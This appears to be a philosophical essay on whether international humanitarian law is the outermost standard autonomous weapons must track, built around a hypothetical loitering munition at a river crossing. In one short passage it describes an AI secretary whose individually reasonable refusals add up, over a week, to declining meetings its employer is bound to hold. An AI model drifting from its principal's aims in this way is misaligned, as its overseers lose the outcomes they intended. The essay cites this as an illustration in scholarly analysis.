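# Is humanitarian law the outermost standard that autonomous weapons must answer to?

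## What does it mean for a weapon to track reasons, and where does humanitarian law come in?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its sensors measure signals such as heat, shape, speed or radar, its software compares the readings with a stored description of a type of target, and a match triggers the strike. Armed forces have long used simple versions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, lists several in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025. They include mines, close-in systems that shoot down incoming missiles, and certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to hit. The person who activates any of these weapons does not know exactly what it will strike, when or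 where.

International humanitarian law, or humanitarian law for short, is the body of rules on how parties may fight a war and whom they must spare. In 2019 states agreed that it applies in full to autonomous weapons, but they have not agreed on whether it is enough. Their disagreement raises a philosophical question. If a weapon followed humanitarian law perfectly in pursuit of a lawful military aim, could it still fail to respond to a reason it ought to have responded to? A weapon has no reasons of its own, so the question makes sense only with an account of how a machine's behaviour can respond to people's reasons. That account grew out of dissatisfaction with an older way of talking about control.

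### Why a human in the loop was not enough

The older approach was to ask where a person stood in relation to "the loop", the cycle in which a weapon detects, selects and fires. A human in the loop approves each strike, while a human on the loop watches and can call a strike off. Article 36, a British non-profit that works on weapons policy, objected in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) that neither position guarantees control. A soldier who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, and who knows nothing else, is in the loop but controls very little. Article 36 asked diplomats to discuss "meaningful human control over individual attacks" instead. Article 36 (2016) later based this demand on two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and pressing "fire" on a computer's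 cue, without understanding, is not meaningful control.

The phrase caught on quickly, though many who used it admitted that nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, looked at how militaries already used weapons and identified some working components: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to be sure that the action is lawful; and the weapon has been properly tested and the operators properly trained. This checklist is sensible, but it doesn't explain why these components add up to control, so it gives no way to tell whether something is missing.

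### Tracking and tracing

The fullest answer came from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They agreed with Article 36 about the button, but also argued that even a person with real causal influence over a weapon may lack control if that person cannot respond properly under the circumstances or misjudges what the weapon can do. Naming an officer to take the blame does not help either. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and convicting someone who had none of these would be unfair, as well as difficult in court.

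They therefore wanted a notion of control that implies responsibility, and they found one in the debate on free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued in 1998 that people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it. The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, meaning that across a fair range of situations, a strong reason to do otherwise would change the action. An agoraphobic who sees that he ought to go out and help someone on the street, but cannot, fails this test. The process must also be the agent's own. This rules out brainwashing but not a coin toss, because someone who knowingly settles an important matter that way has chosen the method and is responsible for the result.

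Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon as part of the process by which people act. They apply Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions to the whole system of commander, operator, screen, software and munition.

Responsiveness to reasons becomes tracking. A system tracks when its behaviour changes as the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts change. To make this exact, the two philosophers borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a true and well-supported belief can still fall short of knowledge, because it may be true by luck. A belief that counts as knowledge must follow the fact: if the fact were otherwise, the person would not hold the belief, and if the fact obtained, the person would. Philosophers call such statements subjunctive conditionals, since they concern what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. Santoni de Sio and van den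 Hoven's military example has an agent who relies on a system, M, to find out whether children are present at a target. Two things must hold:

- If there were no children at the target and the agent used M, M would not report children.
- If there were children at the target and the agent used M, M would report them.

A clean record proves neither. The same paper describes an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but turned out to be detecting the snow behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Likewise, a munition that has never hit a child because none has yet entered its area may not be tracking children at all.

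The system must track not only the facts but also what people have reason to do about them. If the figures at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, they may be a legitimate target. The commander then has less reason to hold fire, and a system that tracks reasons would behave differently. It could do so without understanding anything, just as mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature of a room. The responsiveness can lie in the people, the software, or the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest, for example, that a self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists might still be under control on roads that keep cyclists away.

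Tracing, which replaces ownership, requires that what a system does lead back to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. The familiar example is the drunk driver, who is in no state to be responsible at the moment of the crash but was responsible when choosing to drink. With weapons, the danger is that one person understands the system and another accepts responsibility for it. The programmers may know the machine's limits but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility. If the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the machine, no one meets the tracing condition, even though everyone has acted in good faith.

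Tracking, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it, requires a system to respond to the *relevant* human reasons, but they decline to say whose those are. Operators, designers, programmers, legislators and policy-makers all qualify in principle. This leads them to the surprising conclusion that a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war is under meaningful human control when a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack, since it does what the commander wants, and the commander is plainly guilty. Yet in the same pages they say that current robots fail at tracking because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires. These two judgments are consistent only if "relevant" means something different in each.

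The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp has proposed a way to settle this, which Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) take up in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. A motivating reason is a consideration that someone acts on, while a normative reason counts for or against an action whether or not anyone heeds it. Veluwenkamp argues that meaningful control requires tracking normative reasons, and on that view the war criminal's obedient weapon is not under meaningful control. Asking what a weapon *must* track already leans toward his view, because the question is about the reasons there are, which may be quite different from the ones commanders have in mind.

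### The proximity scale

If many people's reasons can be relevant, it helps to put them in order, as Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci did in work published online in 2019. They started from an old observation in the philosophy of action that one movement can have many true explanations, nested inside each other. A car steers right because the driver wants to leave the motorway, because she wants to get home, and because she wants to sleep well and do her job properly the next day. The philosopher Joseph Raz had extended this series of explanations beyond the individual, to rules and norms that coordinate what many people do.

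Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's proximity scale ranks all such reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. Proximal reasons, such as "brake now", are simple and close in time to the behaviour. Distal reasons, such as plans, laws and social norms, are further away and more general, and they shape behaviour through simpler reasons. The ranking is relative, so a steering command from Earth is still the most proximal reason for a Mars rover's behaviour even though the rover obeys it some 14 minutes late. The most proximal reasons typically come from drivers and other users, more distal ones from governments through laws and regulations, and the most distal from a society through its norms.

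The ranking shows how control can hold at one point and fail at another. In 2016 the driver of a Tesla on "autopilot" died when the car ran into a lorry. The car had responded to his wish to hand over the driving but not to his wish to arrive alive, since it registered neither the lorry nor the fact that he was unready to step in. Baum and colleagues describe a slower version of the same failure. An AI secretary declines meetings, each time for a decent reason, but over a week most of the refusals go to students whom its employer feels bound to supervise. A series of strikes could go wrong in the same way, with each strike within orders but their combined effect contrary to the purpose of the operation.

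Mecacci and Santoni de Sio add a simple scheme in which the more distal reason takes priority when reasons conflict, but they leave it to policy-makers and the public to debate which reasons a given system should track. The scale orders reasons without fixing where the order ends.

### A munition at a river crossing

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio developed their scale for cars. This section applies it to a weapon, and the military ordering is not theirs.

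A brigade has pulled back over a river and needs until dawn to regroup. The enemy's armour can follow only by one bridge, which has a village at its western end. Families from the eastern bank are still crossing on foot and in trucks. To hold the crossing, a soldier launches a loitering munition, sets it to circle over the bridge and three kilometres of road for six hours, and loads a target profile for armoured vehicles. After launch, nobody approves the strike, though the soldier can call the munition off while the radio link lasts.

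| Layer | Whose reason | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's aim | The soldier who launches the munition | Hit an armoured vehicle on the eastern road |
| Commander's intent | The brigade commander | Keep enemy armour east of the river until dawn, and leave the bridge standing |
| Rules of engagement | The armed forces and the government above them | Hit nothing on the bridge itself or within 300 metres of the village clinic |
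| Humanitarian law | States, through treaty and custom | Spare civilians and anyone wounded or surrendering, and keep incidental harm within legal limits |

A strike can fit one layer but not another. If the enemy column gives up at midnight and turns back, its vehicles still match the profile, so a strike would fit the operator's aim but do little for the commander's intent.

Commander's intent has a settled meaning in military doctrine. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Australian version, a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state". Many Western armies say they practise "mission command", in which a commander states this intent and trusts subordinates with the rest. Hepworth and colleagues want to extend the practice to machines. They regard meaningful human control as a hindrance because they think it requires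 a supervisor with direct oversight and the power to intervene, and they point out that the states' expert group on autonomous weapons now speaks of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Their objection is fair against control at the operator's end of the scale, but it does not apply to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who never required a person close to the strike in time or space. A machine that reliably kept within a commander's intent would be tracking a fairly distal reason. Machines may not be able to do so amid the uncertainty of a battlefield, a problem Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge.

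Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when its personnel may use force, and they are often stricter than the law. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on army command, adopts a framework by Boutin and Woodcock that lists explicit, validated rules of engagement as one sign of human control.

Humanitarian law lies beyond all of these, since no commander or single government can rewrite it. It is distal in its origin and generality, but it applies at the moment of the strike. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac 2021), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sets out the core rules with their treaty articles. Under the principle of distinction, the parties must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military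 objectives. The principle also protects fighters who are wounded or have surrendered. Together with civilians and prisoners, they are "protected persons" in a broad sense, though the Fourth Geneva Convention uses the term more narrowly. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty to take precautions requires constant care. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, and cancel the attack if it proves unlawful. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must also carry out a legal review of whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

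These rules are demanding at the crossing. A tank is a military objective by its nature and remains one all night. A bridge, in one of the ICRC's examples, becomes a military objective when enemy forces are about to cross it and may cease to be one an hour later. If the soldier had loaded a profile for the utility trucks that enemy infantry also use, it would have matched the trucks full of families. On the ICRC's reading, whoever activates the munition must make sure beforehand that every strike it could make, anywhere in its area and at any time in its six hours, would be lawful. The ICRC also insists that people must make these legal judgements and cannot delegate them to a machine. This fits the theory of tracking, because to say that the munition tracks humanitarian law is to say that the commander, time limit, sensors and radio link together produce behaviour that would have been different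 if the legally important facts had been different.

### The exhaustiveness claim

Suppose a munition's behaviour follows the soldier's aim, the commander's intent, the rules of engagement and every rule of humanitarian law. The exhaustiveness claim is that this is enough, because humanitarian law contains every reason, beyond the military's own aims and orders, that an autonomous weapon must track. Someone can accept that this list of reasons is complete without thinking the law is perfect.

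The car version of the scale doesn't support treating humanitarian law as the outermost standard, because its far end includes unwritten norms as well as the traffic code. The duty of legal review is also hard to reconcile with that view. According to the ICRC, reviewers must check a new weapon against humanitarian law and "any other applicable rule of international law", so at least one rule of humanitarian law requires them to look beyond humanitarian law.

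People argued over this point before they had a theory of it. Human Rights Watch, an early campaigner against autonomous weapons, charged that they would fail legal standards and also undermine essential "non-legal" safeguards. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) quotes the passage and calls it forceful and unambiguous. If the exhaustiveness claim is true, weapons do not have to answer to those non-legal safeguards.

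Diplomats have mostly asked a different question, whether existing humanitarian law is *sufficient* to govern autonomous weapons. The law could be insufficient merely because it is vague, in which case clearer humanitarian law would solve the problem. The ICRC, a leading authority on humanitarian law, goes somewhat further and says that existing law "does not hold all the answers" to the humanitarian, legal and ethical questions. It treats ethical concerns as beyond the scope of its paper, but maintains that states must address them in addition to the legal requirements. The ICRC therefore believes that some relevant concerns lie outside humanitarian law, but whether a weapon's behaviour must track them is a separate question.

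There are four main candidates for such a layer. The first is the Martens clause, a treaty clause about what protects people where no treaty rule covers the case. The second is public conscience, meaning the moral opinions people actually hold. The third is human rights law, which protects people in peacetime and, on the usual view, in war as well. The fourth is the people at risk, the families on the bridge and perhaps the crews in the tanks, whose claims may count even if no state has written them down.

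## What would have to be true for humanitarian law to be the last layer?

Humanitarian law could be the "last" or "outermost" layer in four senses. It might be the furthest in time from the strike, since states agreed most of its treaty rules decades before the munition went up over the river, while the soldier's aim dates from that evening. It might be the most complex layer, shaping behaviour only through simpler reasons. Nobody can act on "spare civilians" without turning it into something narrower, such as "do not fire at trucks". It might be the layer that the widest group holds, since every state has joined the Geneva Conventions and only one brigade shares its commander's intent. Or it might have the highest priority and prevail over anything that conflicts with it.

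The proximity scale measures only time and complexity. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio note who typically holds which reasons, but this is a rough association, and the scale doesn't include priority. A reason can easily rank high in one of the four senses and low in another. A woman on the bridge has a claim not to die there that night. The claim is simple, concerns the next few minutes and belongs to one person, yet many moral theories would give it very high priority. An officer's family tradition of never firing on a retreating enemy may be generations old and may have shaped his career, but have no authority over the munition.

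The exhaustiveness claim is therefore false if the weapon must track any reason that humanitarian law leaves out, whether or not that reason is more distal than the law.

### Two rules for conflicting reasons

Since the scale does not rank reasons by priority, it needs a separate rule for conflicts. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, restates the algorithm that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketched for cars:

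1. A proximal reason counts only when nothing more distal conflicts with it.
2. Among the reasons that pass rule 1, the system follows the most proximal.

In the example, a driver, Lucy, wants to take the wheel, and the car lets her because nothing more distal conflicts with this. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes back control because driving on would conflict with her more distal aim of getting home safely. The two rules are only one possible policy, and another could put the user's freedom above society's regulations.

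The rules work well at the river crossing as long as humanitarian law is the most distal layer. Suppose an enemy tank comes down the eastern road with nobody else nearby. The soldier's aim favours a strike and nothing more distal conflicts with it, so the munition strikes. Another tank reaches the bridge while no civilians are crossing. Humanitarian law permits an attack, but the rules of engagement forbid hitting anything on the bridge. Rule 1 sets aside the soldier's aim and the part of the commander's intent that favours stopping the tank, so the munition holds fire. The rules of engagement prevail even though humanitarian law is more distal, because a permission to strike does not conflict with an order not to. Later, a tank drives along the road among the families' trucks, so close that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Humanitarian law then prohibits the strike and overrides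 every reason in favour of it.

A further layer could change whether the munition strikes, for example, a tank that has thrown a track and sits in a ditch beside the eastern road. Its four crew members are outside repairing it and may succeed before dawn. They are neither wounded nor surrendering, and there are no civilians nearby. Each of the four layers favours or allows a strike, so the munition strikes. Suppose a fifth layer beyond these contained a single norm, that a weapon should not kill people when its own side would lose little by sparing them. The soldier's aim would conflict with this norm, and the munition would hold fire.

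The two rules give the wrong result, however, if the added layer can also favour a strike. Suppose that the public, enraged by the bombing of its own towns, wants the munition to hit the families' trucks as well. If this demand counts as one of the society's norms, which are at the far end of the scale, rule 1 lets it override the legal prohibition, and the munition attacks civilians. Anyone who wants a layer beyond the law must therefore either give up the principle that the more distal reason prevails or restrict the new layer to reasons for not striking.

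The structure of humanitarian law supports the restriction. The law forbids some attacks and permits others. It imposes some duties to act, such as collecting the wounded, but no general duty to attack. A weapon can therefore hold back from a permitted attack for additional reasons without breaking the law, but no additional reason to strike can make a prohibited attack lawful.

| Humanitarian law | Further reason | What the weapon can lawfully do if it follows both |
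|---|---|---|
| Permits the strike | Favours striking | Strike |
| Permits the strike | Favours refraining | Hold fire |
| Prohibits the strike | Favours striking | Hold fire |
| Prohibits the strike | Favours refraining | Hold fire |

An added layer could lawfully only tighten what the law already requires. It might give the munition a reason to take a lawful shot that the brigade would have passed up, such as one that stops a tank about to fire on the families, but it could not permit a strike that the law forbids. Armies already have rules of engagement that tighten the law in the same way. Baum and colleagues describe a civilian parallel, in which an employer's own standard of confidentiality is stricter than her institution's. She has to choose which standard her AI secretary will follow, and she may not realise that she has chosen until she reviews what the secretary did. A commander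 who launches a munition that follows only the legal minimum has made a similar choice.

None of this proves that breaking the law is always wrong. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) examines a car stuck behind a cyclist on a narrow road where double solid lines prohibit overtaking and the oncoming lane is empty. It reports that a clear majority of automated-vehicle experts recommended overtaking anyway, trading legal compliance against safety, comfort and efficiency. Applying this result to war would be rash, because crossing an empty lane endangers hardly anyone, while the prohibitions of humanitarian law protect people's lives. But the case confirms that a reason's distance on the scale does not determine its priority.

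### Holding the verdict fixed

An added layer can make a lawful difference only where humanitarian law permits a strike. We can therefore test a candidate reason by comparing two situations that differ only in that reason. The law permits the strike in both, and the military's aims and orders are the same. The question is whether the weapon should behave differently. This fixed-verdict test has the same form as the conditionals about children at the target, except that it concerns what the weapon should do rather than what it would do.

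If the exhaustiveness claim is true, the weapon should behave alike in any two situations that share the same legal verdict and the same military aims and orders. Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience, meaning that one thing cannot differ unless the other does. A single counterexample would refute the claim, but repeated failure to find one would not prove it.

Suppose the crew of the disabled tank are either working on it or asleep in a barn far enough away that a strike would kill nobody. In both cases, the law permits the strike and the commander wants the tank out of action. Anyone who thinks the munition should strike at once if the crew are in the barn, but circle for a while if they are beside the tank in case they leave, accepts that the lives of enemy soldiers can be a reason to hold fire even when the law permits killing them.

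The word "permits" complicates the test because it covers strikes that differ from one another. One lawful strike may carry a small risk to a villager and another no risk at all. If the munition should treat them differently, the reason is the villager's safety, which humanitarian law already includes. The duty to take precautions may even require the difference. But suppose the munition should give the villager's safety more weight than the law requires. A defender could reply that the claim still holds because the law includes the reason. That reply would preserve only the claim's wording, since a weapon that protected the villager only as far as the law requires would still behave wrongly.

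Suryana and colleagues ran an experiment on language models that comes close to this test. They gave three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the scene with the cyclist, in which overtaking was always illegal. In one condition they told the model only that it was making decisions for an automated vehicle. In the other they also gave it 13 kinds of human reasons, including safety, rule compliance, comfort and fairness, and always ranked avoiding physical harm first. They ran each configuration 30 times to separate real shifts from random variation, and required the model to acknowledge that overtaking broke the rules, so that ignorance of the law could not explain its choice. They then took the best configuration and varied circumstances such as how soon an oncoming car would arrive and how long the vehicle had already spent behind the cyclist. They found that the stated reasons moved decisions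 towards the experts' recommendation, though the model responded more to some circumstances than to others.

The experiment has two gaps as a model for testing weapons. First, the team always supplied the 13 reasons together, so it is impossible to tell from the results which ones made the difference. Second, the experiment measures only whether behaviour changes. The team relied on the experts' majority view to decide what the car should do, but the two sides dispute what a weapon should do in such cases.

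A candidate reason that makes no difference on the eastern road might make one somewhere else, so the test has to cover many settings. Baum and colleagues adopt the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's view that a feature which favours an action in one case can count against it in another. If a tank is driving away from the bridge, that is usually a reason to hold fire, but if it is heading for a ford upstream, the same movement is a reason to strike sooner.

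### What a weapon must track, and for what purpose

The answers also depend on what "must" means. A weapon might have to track a reason in order to remain under human control, be lawful, or be morally right to use.

For legality, the exhaustiveness claim concerns which law applies. If a weapon follows humanitarian law perfectly, any further legal requirement would have to come from another part of international law or from a clause in humanitarian law that points outside it. Human rights law is a candidate for the first, and the Martens clause for the second. Public conscience and the claims of the people at risk bear mainly on right conduct, unless a legal rule incorporates them.

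The crucial case for control is a commander who knowingly carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon that cannot comply with the law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that this weapon satisfies both the tracking and tracing conditions, although it does not respond to many morally important features of its surroundings. They consider control necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

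If they are right about this case, a weapon can be under control without tracking any reason beyond the military's own. The exhaustiveness claim is then true of control, but only trivially, because control requires no further reasons for humanitarian law to contain. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also hold that deciding which reasons are relevant is itself a moral choice. Two people may disagree about whether a weapon is tracking the relevant reasons because they disagree about the norms it ought to follow. For cars, their own choice goes beyond the law. They want a car to obey every traffic rule and sometimes unwritten conventions too, where these reflect a relevant interest of road users and not one driver's private interpretation.

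Veluwenkamp (2022) sets a stricter standard for control by requiring a system to track normative reasons, which he treats as facts, rather than motivating reasons, which he treats as beliefs and desires. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has the motivating reason but not the normative one. People can also get the facts right but misjudge what those facts give them reason to do. The soldier at the crossing could make the first mistake by taking a tractor for a tank, or the second by recognizing that a truck is full of refugees and treating that as a reason to hit it.

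Veluwenkamp's argument for normative reasons is based on the theory of responsibility that tracking came from. Drug addicts and people under hypnosis act on motivating reasons, but theories like Fischer and Ravizza's treat them as not in control because they can't respond to good reasons for doing something else. A theory of control that relies on these theories for its plausibility has to use the same kind of reason. If Veluwenkamp is right, control and right conduct depend on the same reasons, and the exhaustiveness claim is no longer empty when applied to control.

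He also warns against equating distal reasons with normative ones, since normative and motivating reasons both occur at every level of the scale. A driver's distal reason for turning right may be a mistaken belief that it will help her career. A public's hatred of the enemy is also a distal, motivating reason. So even if public conscience, for example, is more distal than humanitarian law, it doesn't follow that a weapon should respond to it.

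Veluwenkamp himself raises a difficulty for the normative reading. Some reasons are agent-relative, meaning they belong to a particular person, as when a man visits a woman because she is his mother, while others are agent-neutral, meaning they are reasons for anyone. Classical utilitarianism makes all moral reasons agent-neutral, so the fact that a strike would kill a child is the same reason against it for the soldier, the programmer and the minister. A weapon that tracked this reason would not be tracking any one of them in particular, so tracking could not show who was responsible for what the weapon did.

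Veluwenkamp describes three ways supporters of the theory could respond. They can deny that reasons are agent-neutral, which means rejecting many forms of consequentialism. They can return to motivating reasons and lose the support of the theories of responsibility. Or they can leave responsibility entirely to tracing, which he finds most plausible. Baum and colleagues propose instead that normative reasons reach a system through the role of the person who delegates to it, such as a teacher with duties to her students. The reasons then always belong to someone, but the theory covers only cases in which someone has delegated to the system.

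The choice between these answers affects what could count as a layer beyond the law. If tracing alone settles responsibility, tracking can include any normative reason, even the claim of a woman on the bridge whom no officer has heard of. If reasons have to come through a role, a critic of the exhaustiveness claim must show that a commander's or defence minister's role carries obligations to her that go beyond humanitarian law. A defender of the claim can answer that the law defines what soldiers owe to strangers in war.

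Kozlovski doubts that a machine should track only normative reasons in every setting. A gambling addict tells his car to take him to a casino, where he means to gamble away his child's college fund. He has strong reasons not to go, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. Similarly, few commanders would accept a munition that declined a lawful mission because the tactics were poor. This worry about who gets to make bad decisions is fair, but it carries less weight when the decision would harm strangers to the person making it.

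### When the reasons leave the choice open

Kozlovski is mainly concerned that even good reasons may not identify a best option. The argument starts from what Joseph Raz called the "basic belief", that people mostly have several options, any of which they could reasonably take or leave. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find neither better. The two are not exactly equal either, because a slightly higher salary for lawyers would not settle the choice. Often there is no unit for comparing such options, just as there is none for comparing the justice of two immigration policies.

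Philosophers disagree about what to do next. Some attribute the difficulty to vagueness, and would choose one precise meaning of "better" and apply it. Ruth Chang holds that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, and that a person can then settle the choice by committing to one of them. Kozlovski's military example is a mutiny over unpaid wages or poor conditions. Commanders have responded to mutinies in ways ranging from negotiation to executions. An officer has to weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation, and Kozlovski finds it absurd to suppose that a computer could calculate the ideal response.

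Kozlovski argues that no existing way of specifying tracking removes this problem. Restricting a machine to normative reasons does not help, because normative reasons leave the clarinettist undecided. Engineers can set moral limits on where and how a machine operates, but a choice within those limits may still be open. The proximity scale would help only if a reason's proximity were a numerical weight, and there may be no unit for such weights. This last criticism is only partly fair to the two rules, which only need to put reasons in order and so will usually produce an answer. That answer may not be the better one, because a reason does not become stronger by being closer to the behaviour.

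The choice about the disabled tank may be open in this way. The lives of four soldiers count in favour of waiting, a somewhat greater risk that armour reaches the brigade before dawn counts against it, and no unit measures both. The fixed-verdict test might show that striking and waiting are both acceptable. Someone would have to settle the matter in advance, and if the brigade commander did so, the decision would become a military order, which the exhaustiveness claim already allows for. Without such an order, it would not be wrong for the munition to strike without taking the crew's lives into account, so those lives would not be a reason that it *must* track. To refute the exhaustiveness claim, a critic needs a case in which the munition must hold fire even though the law and the military's orders both allow the strike.

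## What is the case for stopping at humanitarian law?

Defenders of the exhaustiveness claim must show that no such case exists. Hardly anyone has defended the claim in those words, though governments that call existing law sufficient come close to doing so. Most of the arguments for it come from lawyers, philosophers and engineers who were working on other problems.

### Counting humanity twice

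Two principles underlie humanitarian law. Military necessity allows for what armies need to do to win, and humanity limits the suffering and destruction they may cause. Schmitt (2010) argues in *Military Necessity and Humanity in International Humanitarian Law* that every rule of humanitarian law is already a compromise between the two. The compromise is explicit in the proportionality rule, which compares civilian harm with military advantage. It is less visible in other rules, such as the one that makes civilians immune from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. If states already gave humanity its proper weight when they made the rules, someone who appeals to it again to stop a lawful strike counts it twice and necessity only once.

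The same argument has been made about military necessity. Some German writers before the First World War held that extreme necessity could override the laws of war. In the Hostage Case of 1948, German generals used necessity to defend the reprisal killing of civilians, and an American tribunal rejected the defence. States had already taken necessity into account when they made the rules, so the generals could not invoke it again to escape them. Schmitt applies this reasoning to both necessity and humanity. In his example, a special forces unit behind enemy lines captures a soldier. The unit cannot complete its mission with a prisoner, and he will raise the alarm if released. The unit could lawfully have shot him before capturing him, but now it may not harm him, even if it has to abandon the mission. States have already settled the balance between necessity and humanity for prisoners, and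 a unit in the field cannot change it.

Schmitt used this argument against the ICRC, which said in 2009 that force against a lawful target must not exceed what is actually necessary in the circumstances. He replied that the law already deals with needless killing by protecting fighters who surrender and forbidding orders to take no prisoners. He argued that a further duty would shift responsibility from the fighter who could give up to the opponent who must guess whether he will. Reeves and Thurnher, in *Are We Reaching a Tipping Point?*, see the same danger of overemphasizing humanity in the debate about autonomous weapons.

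The defender would say that the four men repairing their tank at the river crossing can surrender, and that if they don't, states have already decided that an enemy may attack them. This reply is weaker when the attacker is a munition rather than a soldier, because the men may not have noticed it circling overhead, and it may be unable to recognize a white flag.

The larger problem with Schmitt's argument is that counting something twice is a mistake only when both counts answer the same question. A council that sets a speed limit of 50 km/h has weighed children's safety against drivers' convenience on streets in general. A driver who slows to 30 because a ball has rolled into the road is judging the danger on that street at that moment, which the council did not consider. Likewise, states weighed soldiers' lives when they made enemy forces generally open to attack, but they did not consider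 these four men or how little the brigade might lose by waiting. Schmitt's argument defeats the claim that the strike is *unlawful* because it is inhumane, but the fixed-verdict test assumes the strike is lawful and concerns what the weapon should do next.

Schmitt's own account of the law's development raises another difficulty for the exhaustiveness claim. Before the Second World War, treaties mostly protected soldiers, and the few rules about civilians in the Hague Convention of 1907 mainly concerned occupation. Civilians got their own Geneva Convention only in 1949. Treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions followed in 1997 and 2008. A lawyer in 1910 could have said, as Schmitt did a century later, that states had struck the balance and nobody should add to it. Yet civilians' lives already mattered in 1910, and states later changed the law partly for that reason. Schmitt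 accepts that new circumstances can unsettle the balance, and that the lack of a rule against something does not always make it lawful. He insists that only states can adjust the balance, which may well be true of the law. But a defender of the exhaustiveness claim must also believe that the list of reasons is complete now, and the double-counting argument would have sounded just as convincing at every earlier date when the list was incomplete.

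### When a rule replaces its reasons

Joseph Raz's theory of authority better explains why people shouldn't reconsider the reasons behind the law. Suppose two people ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute. She considers the reasons on each side and decides. If they then weigh those reasons again to see whether to accept her decision, there was no point in asking her. Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* quotes Raz's statement that the decision is "meant to replace the reasons on which it depends". Raz calls this claim the pre-emption thesis.

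An authority has this power only if it is legitimate. Raz's main test is whether people who follow the authority would act more in line with the reasons that already apply to them than if they judged for themselves. *The Problem of Authority*, in which he later revised and defended the account, also requires that getting the answer right be more important than deciding for oneself. This second condition explains why an expert on marriage has no authority over whom anyone marries.

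Humanitarian law does well on both counts. A frightened, exhausted soldier with poor information will probably spare more civilians by obeying a flat ban on attacking them than by judging case by case whether an attack is justified. The theory fits a munition even better in one respect, because a munition has no interest in deciding for itself and so loses nothing by following a rule.

The argument is much less convincing for permissions, yet the exhaustiveness claim depends on its working for strikes that the law permits. In the wording that Himma quotes, the pre-emption thesis concerns an authority that "requires performance" of an action. The ban on attacking civilians fits that wording, but permission to attack a tank requires nothing of the soldier. Similarly, a library that lets people keep books for three weeks doesn't replace their reasons for returning one early, such as a friend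 needing it for an exam.

The defender can respond by drawing on Raz's earlier work, in which he recognized what he called exclusionary permissions, which entitle someone to disregard certain reasons. A person who has done her share for a charity may be entitled to ignore its next appeal, even though it is a good one. Perhaps humanitarian law similarly entitles soldiers to disregard the lives of enemy soldiers. The First Additional Protocol of 1977 gives combatants "the right to participate directly in hostilities". If that right includes an exclusionary permission, a munition may take the crew's lives into account but doesn't have to, and the exhaustiveness claim still stands.

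It is doubtful that states can grant such a permission. The combatant's right protects a soldier from prosecution for lawful acts of war, but immunity from punishment does not free him from moral reasons, just as the lack of a law against lying to friends does not entitle anyone to lie to them. The charity donor is also ignoring a claim on her own generosity, while the soldier would be ignoring the lives of people who never agreed that he could. Under Raz's test of legitimacy, the defender has to prove that those who ignore the crew's lives act better, by the reasons that apply to them, than those who consider them. This could be true of a gunner under fire, who may die while he hesitates. It is harder to believe of a munition that has six hours to spare, feels no fear, and follows instructions people wrote in advance.

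### One law for enemies

Even if the brigade at the river is defending its own country and the tanks across the bridge belong to an invader, humanitarian law treats both armies alike, a principle lawyers call belligerent equality. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, explain it as a practical bargain: if one side had fewer rights because its cause was unjust, compliance would suffer, enforcement would become political and more people would be hurt. Each government would call the other the aggressor, so both armies would turn on any "just cause" setting that engineers built into their munitions.

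One argument for stopping at humanitarian law is that enemies share the Geneva Conventions but may disagree about almost everything else, including religion, history and the value of a soldier's life. Any further standard would have to come from one side's morality, and the other side would have no reason to accept it.

Philosophers disagree about how much moral authority the shared law has. For a long time, most held that soldiers on both sides are moral equals, each entitled to kill the other. Jeff McMahan rejected this view in a 2009 book. He argued that people don't lose their right to life by defending themselves against a wrongful attack, so soldiers who fight for an unjust cause generally do wrong when they kill soldiers who are resisting them. Similarly, a bank robber who shoots a guard can't plead self-defence on the grounds that the guard shot first. McMahan still thinks the law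 should treat both sides alike, because most soldiers believe their cause is just and no impartial court can tell them otherwise during a war. In his view, soldiers should usually obey the law's prohibitions, because violations by one side invite violations by the other, but a legal permission to kill doesn't make the killing right.

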